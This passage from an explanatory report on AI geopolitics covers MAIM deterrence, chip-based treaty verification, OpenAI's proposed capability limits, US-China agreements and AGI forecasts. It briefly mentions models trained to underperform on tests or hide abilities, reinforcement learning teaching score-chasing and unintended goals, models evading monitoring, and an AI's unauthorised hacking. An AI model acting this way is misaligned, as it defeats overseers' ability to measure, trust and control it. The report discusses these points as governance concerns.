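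Companies can also spread training over many data centres, so bombing a few might achieve little. Sabotage partly gets around this, because corrupted code can ruin a training run wherever its chips are. But sabotage comes too late once a developer has finished and copied a model, because even a very large model needs far fewer chips to run than to train.

The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend a clear ladder of responses and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AI may help projects detect spies and resist hacking until missiles are the only remaining threat, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. American companies already have a strong reason to strengthen their security, since the defences that keep out Chinese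 thieves also keep out saboteurs. To preserve MAIM, a government would have to leave its own most valuable projects vulnerable, which it would struggle to justify to voters.

MAIM could therefore delay a bid for dominance and make a leader more cautious, but it is a weak basis for a lasting balance. It is also of little use to most other major powers. Germany and Japan, for example, would be very unlikely to sabotage laboratories in the United States, which defends them.

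### Bargains that would hold the balance in place

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes several "balance of power guarantees", meaning agreements that would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could combine several of these. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

| Agreement | How it would limit a lead | Main difficulty |
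|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | no state gains by training larger models | better algorithms get more from the same computation |
| Cap on total computing power | no state can run far more AI researchers than its rivals | states must track chips around the world |
| Cap on measured ability | limits capability directly | developers can train a model to do badly on tests |
| Shared access to the best models | rivals get the same abilities | someone trustworthy must ensure that the owner shares |
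| Mutual veto | a lagging state can block a frontier training run | states must define which runs need approval |
| Joint frontier project | all members share one effort | members need to cooperate closely on their most sensitive technology |
| Limits on armed forces | the leader cannot turn AI into many more weapons | AI may add power without new weapons, for example in hacking |

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its main purpose is to give a lagging state leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share. They compare the veto to a less explosive version of MAIM.

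Shared access would matter most to Europe and other allies. A developer could place a model on another country's chips so that the country could use it privately but not copy it, and the developer could not take it back. A European hospital with such a model could have kept using it after the American order of June 2026, but it would still have no claim on the next model.

A leader would probably prefer to offer a "sovereignty guarantee". It would keep its lead but promise not to develop technology that could undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, was a promise of this kind. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

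New kinds of weapons make the leader's promise harder to rely on. If AI later produced a threat that the agreement did not foresee, the lagging state would by then be much weaker and unable to demand better terms. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to push for a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. A bargain can solve this commitment problem only if the leader cannot easily break its promise later.

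### Chips that could enforce a promise

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the promise into the chips. A limit on training would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can read all data and instructions that go in or out.
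2. During a training run, the guarantee processors record the work and combine their records across thousands of chips.
3. They produce a signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations. The statement reveals neither the exact number nor anything else about the model.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret key that signs these statements. It can also disable the AI chip for good.
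5. Every three months or so, the guarantee processor needs a software update, without which the AI chip stops working. If several states must approve each update, none of them can change the rules alone.

States could use the system only to check on each other, or they could also have the chips block any work that breaks the rules. Blocking makes the agreement much more binding, because a government could not abandon it overnight and keep using its chips as it liked. It could still leave gradually by making ordinary chips again.

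Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the chips during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in every 1,000. If a batch contains n tampered devices, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of catching any single tampered device. Their chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent if 1,000 devices were tampered with, and almost 100 percent if 29,000 were, which is enough for a 100-day frontier training run. But a thief might need only one tampered device to extract a finished model, so the system would be much better at exposing a large secret training run than at preventing theft.

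Much of this is not yet possible. Petrie and colleagues say that an enclosure able to resist a determined government, and software able to verify complex claims, could take several years to develop. In April 2025 the security features in AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Developers also have no reliable way to test the abilities of a model trained to hide them. A more basic limit is that a chip used to search software for flaws cannot detect whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them.

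Early versions could use seals, cameras and software changes on existing chips. These would be easier to cheat, but might be good enough for states that already trusted each other a little.

Even perfect chips would not make governments want an agreement. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to work out when breaking one would not pay. In their model an agreement is stable if a cheat would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, if uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and if winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance. A rough calculation shows why these numbers belong together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, then cheating is worth

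0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01,

which is almost exactly the value of staying in. A president who put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent and considered victory twice as good as balance would get 1.47 and cheat. Persuading leaders that the race is dangerous may therefore matter as much as designing the hardware.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published two principles for limiting AI that companies could adopt without waiting for a treaty or new chips. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes both. The first is that developers should agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. For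 the first limit, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can reliably monitor what a model does.

OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. In September it paused its most capable training runs at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing.

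OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce them and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have separately called for an international body that could slow frontier development.

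OpenAI would use perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss, alongside other tests to measure how capable a model is. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from tests on its private code.

At Anthropic, Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but objects to basing a limit on this one, partly because it ignores what reinforcement learning adds. His comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports, shows the effect:

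| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If that training rewards the wrong behaviour, it can teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

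A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). On that evidence, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

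How the limits affect the balance of power depends mostly on who accepts them. If the limits halved the speed of American developers while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month American lead would disappear in a year. In practice, Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. But Washington is unlikely to accept losing even part of its lead unless Beijing also accepts limits.

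### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. At the White House in September, they agreed on a dialogue about the technology, which they call "superintelligence", and on a communication channel for serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not make clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

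The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described somewhat larger aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

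Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety rules, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" alone doesn't commit either side to anything the other could check. The leaders did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

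An incident channel between governments could prevent a war that starts with a mistake, for example if one government took an AI system's unauthorised hacking for a deliberate attack. It would not prevent a war that starts because one side fears decline, since it does not change how strong either side expects to become. Only limits on AI or sharing it could change those expectations, and the United States has less reason to offer either while it is ahead.

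Ferguson wants the two countries to move quickly to arms control for AI, similar to what Washington and Moscow eventually agreed for nuclear weapons. They opened a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their strategic weapons until 1972. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, another nine-year wait would probably be far too long.

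## What do experts expect, and which events would change the balance?

Washington and Beijing may never agree on limits, and even if they do, other events may first decide how many countries can build frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 foreign policy leaders about what they expect in 2035. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be and how coherent the rules governing it would be.

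The experts largely agreed about the rules. More than 80 percent scored the coherence of the rules below 50, and the average was 32 (median 29). They disagreed sharply about who would be able to build the technology: 46 percent expected only two or three actors to have that ability, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60 on this question, so an average score would describe a future that few of them expect.

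The majority for diffusion is too small to mean much. If 350 people were a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 350) = 0.052,

or about five points, enough to turn 54 percent into an even split. These people were not a random sample, so the real error could be larger in either direction.

Some of the disagreement may also come from respondents using the same words differently. Two states are now at or near the frontier, but at least three American companies are there and several Chinese ones are only months behind. A respondent who counts states would call frontier AI concentrated, while one who counts companies might not. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that respondents may have understood diffusion differently, or disagreed about whether AI will keep improving predictably as developers use more compute.

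The questions were about capability rather than power. "Two or three actors" could mean the United States and China, which would roughly preserve the present rivalry, or three companies in California, which could end it.

### Events that would concentrate or spread AI

The respondents also judged how particular events would change their forecasts:

| Event | Expected effect on frontier AI | Share of respondents |
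|---|---|---|
| A government nationalises a frontier developer | concentration | more than 60% |
| A serious AI accident | concentration | more than 60% |
| A conflict between the United States and China | concentration | 53% |
| A binding international treaty | concentration | 43% |
| Large protests against AI | little effect | 54% |
| A major open-source frontier release | diffusion | more than 65% |
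| A computing coalition in the Global South | diffusion | more than 65% |

If the United States nationalised its AI companies, the number of states at the frontier would not change. The move would matter most to American allies, who would have to get their AI from the American government and could no longer bargain with rival American companies.

An accident could preserve the balance if every country slowed down afterwards. More than 70 percent of respondents expected an accident to make governance more coherent, which would help. But if only American developers stopped for six months, Chinese developers could make up most or all of the American lead. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades, while France kept building and came to get about 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.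 American orders had already been falling, so the accident was only part of the reason.

Most respondents expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate AI, which somewhat surprised the Council because the two already compete fiercely. The Council suggests that a conflict might lead both to invest more and guard their discoveries more closely. But a war over Taiwan's chip factories could concentrate AI and still shrink the American lead over China.

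The Council thinks that respondents may have had nuclear arms control in mind when they considered a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear states and bound its other members not to build nuclear weapons. A similar treaty for AI, if inspectors could verify it, might keep the United States and China roughly level. But contrary to what Europeans might hope, it could also make Europe's dependence permanent unless European countries obtained a guaranteed share in the technology.

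The open-source release has already partly happened, because Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in the same month as the survey. A Global South coalition could give its members the hardware to run such models, but it would start with a small part of the 5 percent of AI compute outside the United States, China and Europe.

### Assumptions that drive the scenarios

Scenario studies help explain why experts disagree, because each scenario states its assumptions. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures with AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and others trail. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction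 leads the world to halt AGI development. In these scenarios, which countries gain from AGI depends on how many can build it.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman arrive at eight futures by another route. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay of January 2026, which is also available as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. These are the first five:

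| Superintelligence? | Copying | Is China racing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | hard | yes | an arms race whose winner could gain a lasting advantage |
| yes | hard | no | the United States alone at the top |
| yes | easy | yes | rapid spread, with only short leads |
| yes | easy | no | a brief period of American dominance |
| no | hard | yes | a long innovation race with lower stakes |

In the other three worlds, AI also does not reach superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman generally think this would make adopting AI and selling it abroad more important than expensive attempts at a breakthrough.

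Lasting dominance is most plausible in two of the eight worlds, and its probability depends on how likely those worlds are. If superintelligence has a 50 percent chance, copying has a 30 percent chance of being hard, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 15 percent. But they may not be independent, because AI that improves itself might advance faster than imitators can copy it. If superintelligence raised the chance that copying is hard to 60 percent, the chance of both would be 30 percent. So people who agree on the chance of superintelligence can still disagree by a factor of two on the chance of dominance.

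The answers can also change. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence, so the United States might not remain the sole leader for long. Copying has been fairly easy so far, but American efforts to stop chip rental and distillation could make it harder.

A single theft could also move the world from one scenario to another. *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a 2025 forecast in which AI automates AI research and produces superintelligence by early 2028. China still stays almost level with the United States in this forecast because it steals the weights of the leading American model. Very fast progress could therefore leave the balance between the two countries stable, though not necessarily the position of anyone else.

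At the other extreme, the European think tank CFG includes a "Plateau" scenario, in which AI reaches technical limits, settles into useful but narrow applications, and still makes basic reasoning errors in 2026. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. If so, the prediction about reasoning is already wrong, though AI could still level off at a higher level of capability.

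Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose a most likely scenario and then test their policies against more dangerous ones, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. This is sensible for Washington, but their framework is less useful in Brussels because they treat allies mainly as partners who multiply American strength. None of the framework's three questions is about whether those allies could build or copy frontier AI.

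### Can a great power afford the race?

Most of these scenarios assume that someone will keep paying for AI. Niall Ferguson, Eric Schmidt and the Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen question this in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argue that the deciding issue may be who can finance the race. A great power, they say, will struggle to lead in technology, maintain global commitments and provide generous welfare all at once. 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), which translates part of the essay, calls this the imperial trilemma.

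Their main precedent is Britain, which faced an expensive naval race after launching *Dreadnought*, just as the government introduced old-age pensions in 1908. Naval spending nearly doubled between 1900 and 1914. After two world wars, British government debt was about 249 percent of national output, and the government sold imperial assets while it built a welfare state.

One half of this story supports the trilemma better than the other. Before 1914 Britain paid for both battleships and pensions, largely by raising taxes on the rich, though this caused a constitutional crisis. Total war, rather than the arms race, exhausted Britain. An arms race can strain a rich country's politics long before the country runs out of money.

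The essay also uses a simpler test. *Ferguson's Law* (Ferguson, 2025) holds that a great power risks losing that status once it spends more on servicing its debt than on defence. The United States passed this point in 2024. Most of the figures below come from Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), and the shares of output are approximate.

| Spending or borrowing | Amount | Share of the country's output |
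|---|---|---|
| US interest payments, 2024 | $881 billion | 3.0% |
| US defence, 2024 | $874 billion | 3.0% |
| US federal deficit | $2 trillion | 6.3% |
| Capital spending by large US technology companies, 2026 | over $600 billion | 1.9% |
| China's planned national data centre network | $295 billion over five years | 0.3% a year |

On the present course, American interest payments would grow almost 6 percent a year faster than defence spending and reach twice the defence budget by about 2036. This is a serious problem, but comparing interest with defence spending is a crude test, because a country can fail it by spending little on defence. America spends 3 percent of GDP on defence, well below its usual Cold War level. It also borrows in the world's main reserve currency.

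The trilemma fits American AI poorly because private companies pay for most of it. The $600 billion does not come from the federal budget, which pays for pensions and aircraft carriers. AI spending and the budget are still connected because technology companies and the Treasury borrow from many of the same savers, so heavy borrowing by one can raise interest rates for the other. They would be much more closely connected if Washington nationalised a developer or rescued one from bankruptcy.

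AI could also ease the debt problem by speeding up growth. Debt stays constant relative to output if output, including inflation, grows each year by

deficit ÷ debt.

The federal government owes investors roughly $32 trillion, so with a $2 trillion deficit the economy must grow about 6.3 percent a year to keep pace with the debt. Forecasters usually expect about 4 percent, so AI would have to add more than two points. The 1.8 extra points of annual productivity growth that Anthropic estimated in 2025 would come close, if interest rates did not rise with growth. The gain Acemoglu estimated, at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years, would make almost no difference. The United States could instead raise taxes, so the limit is more political than financial. Its governments collect about a quarter of national output, compared with about a third in the average rich country.

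China has fewer military commitments abroad and less generous welfare, so the trilemma constrains it less for now. Its planned data centre network would cost about $59 billion a year, financed mainly with long-term government bonds. That is a tenth of what large American technology companies are spending, though it excludes Chinese companies' own investment. But China's local governments have trillions of dollars of off-budget debt, and the country has to rely on its own savings and state-directed banks, while the United States can also draw on foreign savings.

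Europe may be the best example of the trilemma. Its governments provide generous welfare and rely on the United States for much of their defence, and it has few frontier models. But even in Europe, a lack of money only partly explains why there are so few. Leicht estimates that a frontier project would cost about 0.6 percent of EU output a year, less than many European governments have recently added to their defence budgets.

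### What a fall in AI investment would do

The United States has become more exposed to a loss of confidence in AI than its debt figures show. According to JPMorganChase's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025), AI-related stocks accounted for 80 percent of American earnings growth and 90 percent of growth in capital spending between November 2022 and October 2025. Developers are also borrowing heavily. Zvi notes in *AI #192* that in October 2026 Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt for chips, which it will owe even if its revenue falls short of expectations.

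If the large technology companies halved their capital spending, they would spend about $300 billion less, or 0.9 percent of American output. The direct loss of output would be smaller because many of the chips are imported. Falling share prices could do more harm, since households that lose wealth spend less and the government collects less tax. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt expect a loss of investor confidence to cause serious disruption in the United States. For China, they worry more about overcapacity, with too many companies competing until none makes a profit.

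The White House may try to prevent such a fall. The commentator Zvi writes that Trump intervened in November 2026 to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because the market had dropped so far. If he is right about the motive, AI share prices already influence American policy, and a future president might loosen export controls to protect chipmakers' sales.

A slump would probably narrow the American lead over China by only a few months. If American companies stopped expanding while Chinese compute doubled, the Institute for Progress's figures imply that the lead would fall from 6.5 months to about three. State funding makes it easier for China to keep building through a slump, but China would still lack chips.

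A slump could help Europe and the middle powers, because unused AI data centres could become cheap to rent. When the telecommunications boom ended in 2001, many companies failed, but their fibre-optic cables remained and later internet companies used them cheaply. The opportunity would be shorter this time, because chips become outdated in a few years while a cable can last for decades.

### Forecasts of AGI

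How much a slump or a treaty matters depends partly on whether it comes before AGI. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has changed its estimates repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in August.

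The largest change came in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They now also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

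In December 2025 the group lengthened its timelines, partly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. In November 2026 it shortened them, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast therefore depends heavily on evidence like METR's from Anthropic, some of which could reflect a new training method.

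Sceptics seldom give a date, and they often question something other than the speed of research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly even when it improves quickly. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance.

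These views conflict less than they seem to, because AI could surpass human researchers in 2027 and still take until the late 2030s to transform hospitals, factories and ministries. The earlier date would matter most for hacking and AI research, and the later one for national output. Forecasters who expect AI to do much of the work of adoption would put the dates much closer together.

### Time for rivals to adjust

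The date matters because most ways a country could respond to an AI leader take years. The table below gives rough judgements of what would be possible if each effort began now.

| Arrival of AGI | China | Europe and other allies | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | existing chips, smuggling and rented computing | stored open-weight models and negotiated access | a channel for reporting incidents |
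| around 2031 | more Huawei chips, though probably still a shortage | the EU's planned computing centres, perhaps a joint frontier model | inspections and early chip-based checks |
| after 2035 | possibly an advanced chip industry of its own | time to build and replace several generations of models | a treaty with tested verification |

If AGI arrives in 2027, each country will mostly have to use what it already has, which favours the United States and leaves Europe weakest. A joint European project of the kind Leicht describes would take about four years and so finish too late. If AGI arrives after 2035, today's American lead may matter little, because many newer generations of models will have replaced the current ones.

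American strategy also depends on when AGI arrives. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* argues that much of the case for current US technology policy no longer holds if the bet on AGI is wrong. Ding similarly objects that the drawbacks of chip controls grow the longer AGI takes. A government unsure of the date could tighten the controls that are easiest to reverse and avoid using all its leverage at once.

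Waiting for certainty is also risky. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It lists slow adoption of AI as a possible cause of economic and military decline. For a middle power, the best early investments are useful under several forecasts. Training people to use AI and building data centres that can run open-weight models would help whether AGI arrived in 2028 or not at all, while a $500 billion frontier project would pay off in far fewer cases.

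In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. The title suggests one possible benefit, that governments would spend less time guessing what their rivals can do. But if AGI does give one country a large advantage, faster development would also leave its rivals less time to protect their submarines, find other suppliers or negotiate. It would therefore be stabilising only if the capabilities it revealed turned out to be roughly equal.
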